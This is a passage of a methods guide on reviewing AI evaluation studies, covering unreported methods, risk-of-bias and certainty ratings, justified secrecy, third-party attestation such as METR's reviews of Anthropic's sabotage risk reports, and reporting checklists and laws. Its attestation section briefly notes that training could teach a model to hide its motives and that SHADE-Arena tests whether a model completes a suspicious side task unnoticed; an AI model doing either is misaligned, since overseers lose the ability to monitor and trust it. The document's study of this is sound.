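Reviewers must also judge how well each study was conducted, but a paper may leave out the details they need. If a paper on a randomised trial doesn't say whether upcoming assignments were concealed, the researchers may have concealed them and forgotten to say so, or the person enrolling participants may have seen who would get the treatment and steered healthier people towards it.

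The trials of the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group, described at the start, support the charitable reading, because all of them had concealed the assignments but fewer than half of the papers said so. For *Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials*, Soares, Daniels and colleagues (2004) compared the papers with the group's protocols, and the group's statistical office checked the data. But the group was unusual. It assigned patients through a central office, and each protocol had to pass several reviews, including one by the US National Cancer Institute. Two of the study's seven researchers also worked in the group's statistical unit. In a published reply, *Quality of trial methods is not good in all disciplines*, Handoll (2004) pointed out that such an established and motivated group is likely to run its trials well.

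The results were less reassuring in a more ordinary sample. *Comparison of descriptions of allocation concealment in trial protocols* (2005) examined 102 trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 96 of them, the publication didn't make clear whether allocation was adequately concealed. The protocols described adequate concealment for 15 of those 96 trials, were also unclear for 80, and described an inadequate method for one. Under looser criteria, 83 publications were unclear, and 33 of those trials had a protocol that described adequate concealment. Researchers may have concealed allocation adequately even when the protocol was unclear, so these figures are a minimum for how many trials did so.

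When researchers are asked about methods their papers didn't mention, their answers can differ greatly by method. For the paper *An observational study found that authors of randomized controlled trials*, 98 authors answered questions about their own trials. Among those whose papers did not mention concealment, 96% said they had used it. Among those whose papers did not say whether participants were blind to their treatment, only 20% said participants were blind. Some authors may have described their trials too favorably, but that can't easily explain such a large difference between the two methods.

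For *Randomized trials published in some Chinese journals* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2009), trained interviewers asked researchers how they had assigned people to groups. Researchers answered for 2,235 trials, all described as randomised, but only 207 of these (9.3%) had used a proper random method. (The abstract gives 6.8%, which counts trials whose researchers refused or could not be reached as failures.) Most of the researchers had misunderstood what randomisation requires, while 115 knew that their description was wrong. All the trials of drugs awaiting approval, which needed a licence from the regulator, were properly randomised.

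These findings are easier to reconcile once the reviewer considers how common a step is in the field. Let *π* be the share of studies that took the step and *a* the share of those that reported it. If nobody claims a step they skipped, the probability that a silent study took it is

*π*(1 − *a*) / [*π*(1 − *a*) + 1 − *π*].

Suppose 40% of the researchers who take a given methodological step report it, roughly the rate in the cancer trials. If 90% of studies in a field take the step, there is an 84% chance that a study that doesn't mention it took it anyway. If only 20% do, the chance is 13%. A reviewer can therefore infer little from an omission until someone has measured how common the step is in that field. These figures also assume that no study reports a step it didn't take. Wu and colleagues show that this assumption can fail badly, so a reviewer should look for a description of the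 method and not just the word "randomised".

There is little evidence on normal practice in AI studies. The ReproHum team found flaws in all six experiments it prepared to repeat, which is a reason not to assume good practice, but six experiments are too few to estimate *π*. Some cases don't need an estimate. If a report of a chatbot trial doesn't say whether participants were blinded, they almost certainly were not, because people can see whether they have a chatbot.

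### Risk of bias and certainty

Health reviewers often rate the risk of bias in randomised trials with RoB 2, a Cochrane tool with five domains: randomisation, departures from the intended treatment, missing results, measurement of the outcome, and selection of which results to report. Each domain is rated "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk". A rating of "some concerns" can mean either a known minor weakness or a lack of information.

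*AutoAnalysis* and the 2024 review instead relied mainly on peer review to exclude weak studies. Peer review is a crude filter that would not distinguish an experiment in which all participants followed the same order from one that balanced the order across participants.

Two medical reviews from 2026 show how missing information affects risk-of-bias ratings. *Dietary Supplements and Oxidative Stress Management in Young Adults Following Intensive Exercise* found that half of its studies did not describe allocation concealment. The review states that this prevents a confident rating but does not show that concealment was inadequate. *Adjunctive Use of Platelet‐Rich Plasma With Fractional CO2 Laser* rated all seven of its trials "some concerns" for randomisation because they had described it too briefly. Yet it rated one trial "low risk" overall and the other six "some concerns". Under the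 tool's rules, a trial is low risk overall only if it is rated low in every domain, and a high rating in any domain makes the whole trial high risk. One of the seven trials had a high rating in a domain, so the review should have rated one trial high risk overall and none low risk.

Reviewers can also rate the same trial differently. *The quality of reporting might not reflect the quality of the study* (2012) describes this across several reviews and suggests unclear writing in the trial reports as one possible reason.

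Rating trials' quality from poorly reported methods can produce a false link between quality and effect size. *Published methodological quality of randomized controlled trials* (Mhaskar, Djulbegovic and colleagues, 2012) compared protocols with publications for 429 cancer trials. Effects in trials that reported concealment poorly differed by 6% from those in other trials, and the difference for blinding was 24%. When the researchers judged the actual methods from the protocols, they found no link between quality and effect size. A reviewer with only the publications might have adjusted for a bias that the methods had not caused.

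Reviewers finish by rating their certainty in the combined result. Many health reviewers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Reviewers can lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, imprecision, suspected publication bias, or indirectness, meaning that the studies differ from the situation the reader cares about.

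The omissions in the invented abstract would affect several of these judgements. It leaves out how the team chose the order of conditions, which raises the risk of bias. It omits the correlation, so the interval may be wide enough to count as imprecise. It also omits the engineers' experience, so a reader with a senior team cannot judge how direct the evidence is. Reviewers should not penalise the same gap twice. For example, they might lower the rating for indirectness because expertise was unreported, then lower it again for inconsistency that expertise would have explained.

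A low certainty rating means the true effect may be much larger or smaller than the estimate. So if a review of whether AI helps people do something dangerous reports a small effect with low certainty, the true effect could still be large.

### How to treat "not reported"

Reviewers should record "not reported" as a separate answer from "no". This also applies when AI agents extract the data, since a language model may fill a gap with a plausible guess. In *AutoAnalysis*, a second agent from a different developer checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. With a sample this small, the true share of papers containing an error could still be about 10%. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves call for larger independent checks, including checks of the moderators, where unreported details cause the most trouble.

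Reviewers can next check the supplementary files, the preregistration, the trial register, and any public data for the missing information. The 2024 team calculated several missing standard deviations from shared data. A plan is weaker evidence than data because the researchers may not have followed it.

If the reviewer cannot find the detail anywhere, they can write to the authors, although the ReproHum team got replies for only 39% of its papers. A question that requires a description, such as "How did you decide which engineers began with explanations?", works better than "Did you randomise the order?", which invites a yes. Wu and colleagues could identify false claims because their interviewers asked about the method. The review should mark which details came from authors' replies, since readers cannot check them in the paper.

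When the authors don't reply, the reviewer can often set bounds on the missing result. Suppose a paper with the invented study's design reports only "no significant difference" between conditions. If the correlation was 0.5, an effect larger than about 0.42 in either direction would have been significant, so the unreported effect lies between −0.42 and 0.42. The reviewer can run the meta-analysis with −0.42, 0 and 0.42 in turn, which is better than dropping the study and keeping only those with impressive numbers.

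For an unreported correlation, the reviewer can borrow a value from similar studies that published their data, state where it came from, and repeat the analysis with lower and higher values. In the invented study, reasonable values would be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If the pooled result hardly changes, the missing correlation doesn't matter. If the conclusion depends on the assumed value, the review should give the full range of results instead of one estimate.

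When studies don't fully report their methods, a reviewer can make a similar comparison by pooling all the studies, then only those that describe an adequate method, and then all except those with a known flaw. A large difference between the first two results is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the incompletely reported studies were biased, since the more fully reported studies may also have used different tasks or better models.

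## What may be withheld, and what should stand in its place?

A developer may leave its test questions out of a model report because they describe how to make a weapon or because they are embarrassingly easy, and readers can't tell which from the omission alone. ISED recommends that evaluators share as much as possible by default and choose deliberately what to withhold. Readers can judge that choice only if the report states what is missing and why.

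### Five reasons for secrecy

The most serious reason for withholding information is that someone could use it to do harm. Some tests of dangerous knowledge include detailed correct answers, and a full account of adversarial testing could show readers how to get past a model's safeguards. This risk justifies withholding questions, answers, transcripts and successful methods, but seldom the number of questions, the graders' qualifications, the model version or the confidence interval. But ISED warns evaluators to consider what readers could infer from published details. For example, a table of scores by topic might show an attacker which subjects a model knows best.

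A second reason to withhold material is to keep test questions out of the training data of later models. It justifies withholding only the questions and answers. A team can still describe the topics, the format and how it checked the answer key. It can also publish the questions once it stops using the test, which it could not do with instructions for a weapon.

A report can protect participants' privacy and still describe them as a group. Paskov and colleagues withheld the names of the 16 people they interviewed about uplift studies and cleared every quotation with them. They still reported how they found the interviewees and how many had doctorates (seven), worked in government (one) or had at least 16 years' experience (three). Because these are separate totals, a reader can't tell whether the government employee has a doctorate. The team in the invented study of 24 engineers would need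 to take similar care with its score file, since an engineer's job title, age and years of experience could together identify them to a colleague. Giving age and experience in broad bands would reduce that risk.

Commercial secrecy is the hardest reason to limit, because almost any fact about a product has some value to a competitor. It can plausibly justify withholding training methods, the software around a model and plans for unreleased models, but not the number of people who graded the answers. In its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic redacts commercially sensitive information only when publication would reveal more than the public benefit justifies. The company makes that judgement itself, although it also asks reviewers to comment on it.

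Laws and contracts can forbid disclosure. In a sample text by McCaslin and colleagues, a fictional developer explains that it did not test human experts because its questions fall under US export controls. It would have had to recruit only people who legally count as US persons and wait six to twelve months for approvals. The controls restrict who may see the questions, but the developer can still explain the problem publicly. Fear of a lawsuit is a much weaker excuse for withholding a bad result, because that result is what readers most need to know.

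### Substitutes for missing details

A report can replace most withheld details with something less informative but still useful.

| Substitute | What a reader can still check | What the reader must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted example question | The format, the length and the kind of task | That the hidden parts are correct and the example is typical |
| Synthetic example, written for publication | The format and style | That the real questions resemble it |
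| Description of how the team built and validated the test | Whether the procedure was sensible | That the team followed it |
| Held-out questions, which the team keeps private | The published questions, and the gap between the two scores | The private questions and the score on them |
| Fuller report to a trusted body | Whether the body confirms that it received the report | Everything in the fuller report |
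| Third-party attestation | Who provided it, what they say they saw, and their declared ties | Their competence and candour |

McCaslin and colleagues show how much a redacted question can convey. In their fictional example, redactions hide the sensitive terms and about 1,050 words of the answer, but readers can still see that the question asks for four things, including a detailed procedure. The developer adds that the question is at the 54th percentile for difficulty, which readers can't verify. When even a redacted question would reveal too much, ISED suggests describing how the team created and validated the dataset, possibly with synthetic examples.

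To limit leakage, ISED recommends publishing only part of a test. If a team divides its questions at random and a model does much better on the published ones, the model has probably seen them. Suppose a test has 300 public and 100 private questions, and a model scores 85% on the public ones and 70% on the private ones. The 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 380 public and 20 private questions, the margin would be about 20 points, and the same difference could be due to chance.

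How much to withhold is still an open question, according to ISED, but only a large private share reduces the risk substantially. Developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones and train on those. This could also raise the score on the private questions, so a small gap between the public and private scores doesn't rule out this effect. Some teams put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in their published test files. A model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on the file, but this doesn't help if someone copies the questions without the string.

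ISED also distinguishes three audiences that need different levels of detail: the public, trusted actors such as governments and oversight bodies, and the developers or owners of the system. For an adversarial test, the public report could say how many testers took part, what skills they had, how many hours they spent and how often they succeeded. A government institute could also see the methods, and the developer would get whatever it needed to fix the weakness. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested consulting advisory boards of scientific and subject experts on such decisions, so that researchers do not have to judge the danger alone.

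### Third-party attestation

STREAM accepts third-party attestation, a statement by an independent body that has seen the sensitive details, in place of the details themselves. The model report must confirm that the developer gave that body, such as a government AI safety institute, the specific omitted details. A footnote on methods that could defeat safeguards mentions only sharing them with at least one third party. If that party publishes nothing, readers have to rely on the developer's claim that someone else examined the methods.

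STREAM doesn't prescribe what the statement should contain, and one that said only "we have seen the withheld material" would be of little use. Two METR reviews of Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk provide a better model. Sabotage risk is the risk that an AI system will act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave METR both the full and the redacted text. METR assessed the scope of the redactions, the reasons given for them, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether any redacted passage mattered to its disagreements with the report. It found the redactions justified and accurately marked. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic stated in the public version that it had shared certain redacted estimates, which were important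 to METR's conclusions.

METR's questions also led Anthropic to correct an error. Anthropic had first indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it could teach a model to hide its motives. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised its report. However, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much it had scaled up training. METR also interviewed only one employee to check the company's written answers, which remain unpublished.

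METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, examines five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside. METR still concluded that publishing the five passages would not significantly improve the public's understanding of the risk.

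A more important omission was not marked as a redaction. Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments with SHADE-Arena had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The risk report didn't mention these problems, and readers know about them only from METR's review. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published each thing it disclosed in private, so a report whose redactions are judged reasonable may still be incomplete.

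Readers also need to know how much control the developer had over the reviewer. Anthropic had the right to review METR's 2025 document before publication but made no changes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no right to approve METR's public report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But each company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, and METR noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Because METR disclosed these terms, readers know that material may have been removed without a redaction mark.

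Some risk assessments have had no such review. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks from Claude Mythos 5.1, objects that the company disclosed no independent assessment of its non-public evidence. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, that report does include a review by Anthropic's own model, Mythos 5, which had access to internal messages, documents and code. A review by a developer's own model may find real mistakes, but it is not independent attestation.

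### How much secrecy is justified?

Authors can't take back a dangerous method after publishing it, and they can't know which missing piece an attacker needs. A detail that looks harmless in one paper may complete a procedure described in another. Confidentiality also lets outsiders see evidence they otherwise would not. METR read unredacted reports and internal reviews partly because it had agreed not to publish them. If everything shown to an evaluator became public, developers might show evaluators less or write less down.

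The developer usually decides what to keep secret and also benefits from looking safe. McCaslin and colleagues point to Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years, and Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests. The Russian-language news article *OpenAI и Anthropic скрывают риски ИИ* reports scientists' concern that information about an AI model's weaknesses is often the same information that a company considers a trade secret.

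Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it approves reports by new evaluators, while OpenAI says its cuts protect confidential information. A developer can reasonably have the right to remove specific secrets, but if its approval were required for the whole report, it could also block conclusions it dislikes.

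METR's two reviews suggest that marked redactions can be mostly reasonable, at least at one company that agreed to outside review. The reviews are much weaker evidence about unmarked omissions or companies that refuse outside review. The Merck and Volkswagen scandals show that companies sometimes hide harm, but not how often AI developers do.

Developers have a strong case for withholding the text of dangerous questions and methods of attack, but a weak one for withholding most of what reporting standards require. STREAM would have accepted redacted versions even of the example questions that were missing from the model reports Reed and colleagues rated. A developer that withholds a sample size or a model version should have to explain what harm disclosing it could do.

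### When only a third party has seen the methods

A reviewer who wants to include such a study should first find out what the third party saw. The reviewer should record "attested" separately from "reported" and "not reported", and use it only for the details that the third party's statement covers. If a government institute confirms that the test questions were relevant, the reviewer still doesn't know whether the graders were blind to the condition. The reviewer should also check the third party's ties to the developer and which of its conclusions depend on private evidence. METR tries to mark such conclusions in its reviews.

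The reviewer can then ask for facts that reveal no secrets. Suppose the code changes in the invented study belonged to a bank that would not let the team publish them. A third party with access could confirm that the team planted the faults before the model wrote its explanations, describe how the team chose the order of conditions, and calculate the correlation between each engineer's two scores. It could also run the reviewer's analysis code on the confidential data and return only the totals. *Review of the CB risk determination* similarly proposes that assessors of AI risk should at least have access to all the non-public data behind the developer's conclusion and get answers to follow-up questions.

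If the third party checked how the team assigned participants, the reviewer might reasonably rate that part of the study as having a low risk of bias. The attestation should not improve the rating of any part that the third party did not check.

The reviewer should also calculate the combined result with and without the attested study. If three fully reported studies have an average effect of 0.2 and the attested one has an effect of 0.8, the average is 0.35 with equal weights and 0.2 without the attested study. Readers should see both figures, because they may trust the third party more or less than the reviewer does. If the conclusion depends on the attested study, the best remedy is a new study of the same question using materials that the researchers can publish.

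## Do reporting standards improve reporting, and what are the objections?

Medicine has used reporting standards the longest, so it offers the best evidence on whether they work. Researchers have compared journals that endorse CONSORT, the checklist for randomised medical trials, with journals that do not. They have also randomly assigned some manuscripts to stricter handling.

*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. The review compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not on 27 measures: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four details of blinding and a total score. Reporting was more complete in endorsing journals on 25 of the measures, though only five of the differences were significant at the strict threshold of 0.01.

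Trial reports in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely as those in other journals to describe adequately how upcoming treatment assignments were concealed (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61). If 30% of reports in other journals did this, about 54% in endorsing journals would. Their total scores were also 0.68 standard deviations higher. But reports in the two groups of journals were equally good at describing the treatment itself, and many papers had been useless to doctors because they left that description out.

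None of the evaluations was a randomised trial. Journals that endorse CONSORT may also have more demanding editors or attract better-funded research, and either could explain the difference. Three of the summary's five authors also led the CONSORT group, as they disclose. The evidence for other guidelines is even weaker. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* cites an inconclusive review of nine of them.

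### Endorsement is not enforcement

The Cochrane review counted a journal as an endorser if an editorial supported CONSORT, if the instructions to authors recommended it, or if authors had to submit a completed checklist. Turner and colleagues found too little information to tell whether editors then checked that papers followed CONSORT. A 2014 survey of 168 leading journals, *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals*, found that 106 mentioned CONSORT but only 44 required authors to use it.

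Even a required checklist may achieve little if nobody checks it against the paper. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested this at the journal PLOS ONE with ARRIVE, the standard for animal research. The trial randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts to either normal handling or a request for a completed checklist showing the page where each item appeared. Most authors who were asked for a checklist sent one, but nobody checked it.

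The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts, and none met all 38 parts of ARRIVE. The median paper met 39.5% of the relevant parts in the checklist group and 36.8% in the other group. The only part that improved significantly was the description of the animals' care, such as their food and lighting, which 74% of papers in the checklist group gave properly, compared with 52% of the others. More papers also stated whether the researchers had assigned animals at random (42% compared with 29%), but the team did not test that difference for significance. Manuscripts in the checklist group spent a median of nine days in the editorial office, three more than the others.

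Reminding peer reviewers has not clearly helped either. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two trials in which the reviewers of half the manuscripts received an email listing ten important items that authors often leave out. In published trial results, authors adequately reported 69.3% of these items with the email and 66.6% without it (95% interval for the difference −2.6 to 8.0 points). In published trial protocols, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. The interval for trial results allows for a small benefit, but one of less than one extra item in ten. An earlier meta-analysis of 152 manuscripts, in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, also found no clear effect when reviewers used a checklist.

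Reporting seems to improve more when a specialist checks the paper and asks for specific changes. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which a researcher who knew CONSORT well checked 12 manuscripts for eight core items and told the authors exactly what to add. One sample request was to state who was blind to the treatment instead of just calling the trial "double-blind". After adjustment for the quality of the first drafts, these manuscripts reported about 1.4 more items adequately than 12 other manuscripts did (95% interval 0.3 to 2.6).

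The trial was very small, and the journal rejected six of the 24 manuscripts before the authors could revise them. The team scored each of those as eight minus its original score, because it considered rejecting a badly reported trial an editorial success, so the worst of these drafts got the highest scores. The method is also slow. Each check took 87 minutes on average, so a conference with 5,000 papers would need 7,250 hours, or about four years of one person's full-time work.

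In 2013, Nature journals introduced a less laborious form of enforcement by requiring authors to complete a checklist during revision. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) examined 448 articles from before and after the change, along with matched articles from other journals. According to Hair and colleagues, reporting improved significantly compared with the other journals. The timing may have helped, because authors revising a paper know that an editor will read it again and can still reject it.

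### The NeurIPS and ACL checklists

Two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS for machine learning and ACL for language processing, have their own checklists. Dhar and colleagues compared both with 22 concerns about evaluation that they found in a literature review. The ACL checklist addresses eight of the concerns and the NeurIPS checklist six.

Both checklists include questions about how authors divided their data between training and testing, how uncertain the results are, and what instructions and pay human participants received. Only the ACL checklist covers the settings of the scoring software and discourages tuning a system on the test data. Neither has an item on whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure or whether its answer key is right, so an author could answer every question honestly and still report a score from a test whose answer key has many errors.

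The evidence on what these checklists achieve comes from comparisons over time. When NeurIPS introduced a checklist in 2019, the share of accepted papers with a link to code rose from about half the year before to about three-quarters. But the conference also began encouraging authors to share code at the same time, so the checklist may not have caused the rise. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) analysed 10,405 responses to an earlier checklist for language-processing conferences and found that authors reported several kinds of detail more often after the checklist appeared. Papers with more "yes" answers were also more likely to be accepted. This may be because careful authors write better papers, but it still gives other authors a reason to answer "yes" too readily.

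### Box-ticking and gaming

A common objection to checklists is that authors tick the boxes and carry on as before. The PLOS ONE trial is good evidence for this, since most authors returned the form but their papers hardly changed. A checklist also can't repair a badly designed study after it is over, though it can help readers see the flaws. Filling in the form before the study starts may improve conduct as well. For example, a team that has to list which graders will be blind to the condition may notice that none will be. The trials above could not test this because they all began after the authors had written their manuscripts.

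Authors can also shape a report to please reviewers. For *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI*, Felix Navarro, Syriani and Arawjo (2026) interviewed 18 researchers who had written human-computer interaction (HCI) papers about systems that contain a language model. One said their paper never mentioned that a small change to a prompt had disrupted a workshop. Some were reluctant to describe how they had developed their prompts, because trial and error might look unscientific. Five had played down the language model when presenting their work, to avoid hostile reviews.

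These researchers had learned that being candid could get their papers rejected. A standard question about how many prompts the team tried could help by making trial and error seem normal. Reviewers would also have to stop penalising honest answers.

Random checks would make false answers riskier. Checking one in ten of the conference's 5,000 papers as thoroughly as Blanco and colleagues did would take 725 hours, compared with 7,250 for all of them. An author who misreported something in each of three papers would have a 27% chance of having at least one checked. None of the trials above tested this approach.

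### Cost, fit and too many lists

One interviewed author had to run a technical comparison costing about $20,000 to get a paper accepted, an expense many small teams could not afford. That was a demand for another experiment, whereas a reporting standard would only require the team to state which models it had and had not tested.

Reporting takes time. The nine researchers who tried the human-robot reporting form for Holthaus and colleagues cited the extra work for authors as a drawback, and one comment was that the form would be easier to fill in at submission than afterwards. Six of the nine still thought a mandatory form would benefit authors, and seven thought it would benefit reviewers. These are opinions, and the evaluation did not measure whether the form makes studies easier to reproduce.

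The same researchers criticised the form for its focus on quantitative studies. A researcher who spends three months observing how a family treats its robot may have no hypothesis or control group to enter. Holthaus and colleagues suggest showing each field only for the types of study it applies to, which would solve much of this problem.

In the HCI interviews, ten of the 18 authors described a clash with reviewers from more technical fields. Fourteen felt they now had to add a technical evaluation to their user study, even if their contribution was a new way for people to interact with a computer. Many cared less about whether someone else could reproduce their exact numbers than whether they could rebuild the interaction with another model. Felix Navarro and colleagues therefore considered a checklist premature and offered softer "considerations" instead. They also worried that a standard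 form would push authors to put AI at the centre of papers about something else.

Most of the authors interviewed also opposed requiring papers to report every prompt. They preferred to report only prompts that are central to the paper's claims, hard to write or useful to others. This makes sense for a system with hundreds of prompts, including minor ones such as the prompt behind a "summarise" button. It works less well for a safety claim, because the author alone decides what is central, and a small change to a prompt can matter more than expected. If the prompts contain nothing sensitive, the team can put them all in a public repository and discuss only the important ones in the paper. The interviews may overrepresent discontent, since people with bad experiences of peer review had more reason to volunteer.

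The number of checklists is itself a problem. The team behind the invented study of 24 engineers could reasonably consult GUIDE-LLM (14 items), RUSH (106) and the guidelines for randomised trials of AI access (33), a total of 153 items, some of which cover the same facts. Hair and colleagues suggest starting with the few items that matter most. The eight items in Blanco's trial are a good model, because reviewers need them to judge the risk of bias and authors often report them badly.

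### Records that software fills in

Filling in a form often means copying facts already stored on a computer. Reuel and colleagues, who built the Evaluation Cards catalogue, argue that hand-filled forms are demanding, duplicate work across teams, and have not been widely adopted. A machine-readable record instead stores each fact in a named field so that software can collect and compare it. The testing software can write the model version, settings, prompts and scores into the record as the test runs. The same field could then supply the model version to every checklist that requires it.

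Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, measured how much ordinary papers leave out. They checked 23 machine-learning papers from 2024 against 8,921 requirements (about 388 per paper) that experts had listed for reproducing them. The papers fully specified only 45.4% of the requirements, and 37.3% of those for writing the code. Missing hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training a model, made up 26.2% of the gaps, or roughly 55 per paper.

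The comparison used only the text of the papers, so some of the missing details may be in published code. The requirements come from PaperBench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce research, and a reader needs far fewer details just to judge a paper's main claim.

Liu and colleagues propose replacing the paper with a structured folder containing its claims, code, raw results and a history of the work, including failed attempts. When researchers work with an AI coding agent, a background program extracts this history from their conversations and labels each step as the person's or the AI's. In tests, AI agents correctly answered 93.7% of questions about a study using such folders, compared with 72.4% using the paper and its code. Their success rate at reproducing results rose much less, from 57.4% to 64.4%, so missing information was only part of the difficulty.

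Automatic records can also show how many set-ups a team tried, which authors have little incentive to report. But a team can still hide its first attempts by running them outside the logging system.

Logs are much less informative about people. The table shows what software could and could not record in the invented study.

| Part of the study | What software can record | What someone has to find out and write down |
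|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Their answers to a background questionnaire | How the team recruited them, and whether they knew the researchers |
| Instructions | The text on the screen | What the experimenter said aloud |
| Explanations | When each one appeared, and for how long | Whether the engineer read and understood it |
| Outside help | Websites opened on the study's computer | Use of a phone, or advice from a colleague |
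| Exclusions | Which scores the team removed | Why, and whether the team had seen the results |

Reuel and colleagues accept a similar limit for tests of AI models. They leave decisions with no published trace, such as those about pilot runs, out of their records and rely on preregistration to document them.

### What developers must report by law

The main laws on AI evaluations apply only to developers of the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them and document the results. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025.

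Under the Code, a developer must send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model that describes the evaluations and their results. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This is stricter than STREAM, which requires only one example question and lets the developer choose it. But STREAM is meant for public reports. The Code requires developers to publish only a summary of their report, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

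California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and material that threatens security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

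SB 53 does not specify which details a summary must contain, such as the number of questions, the graders' qualifications or the number of attempts. A developer could probably comply with a few paragraphs that meet almost none of STREAM's 28 criteria.

New York's RAISE Act was originally more demanding on this point. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to replicate them, though developers could keep that record private. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.
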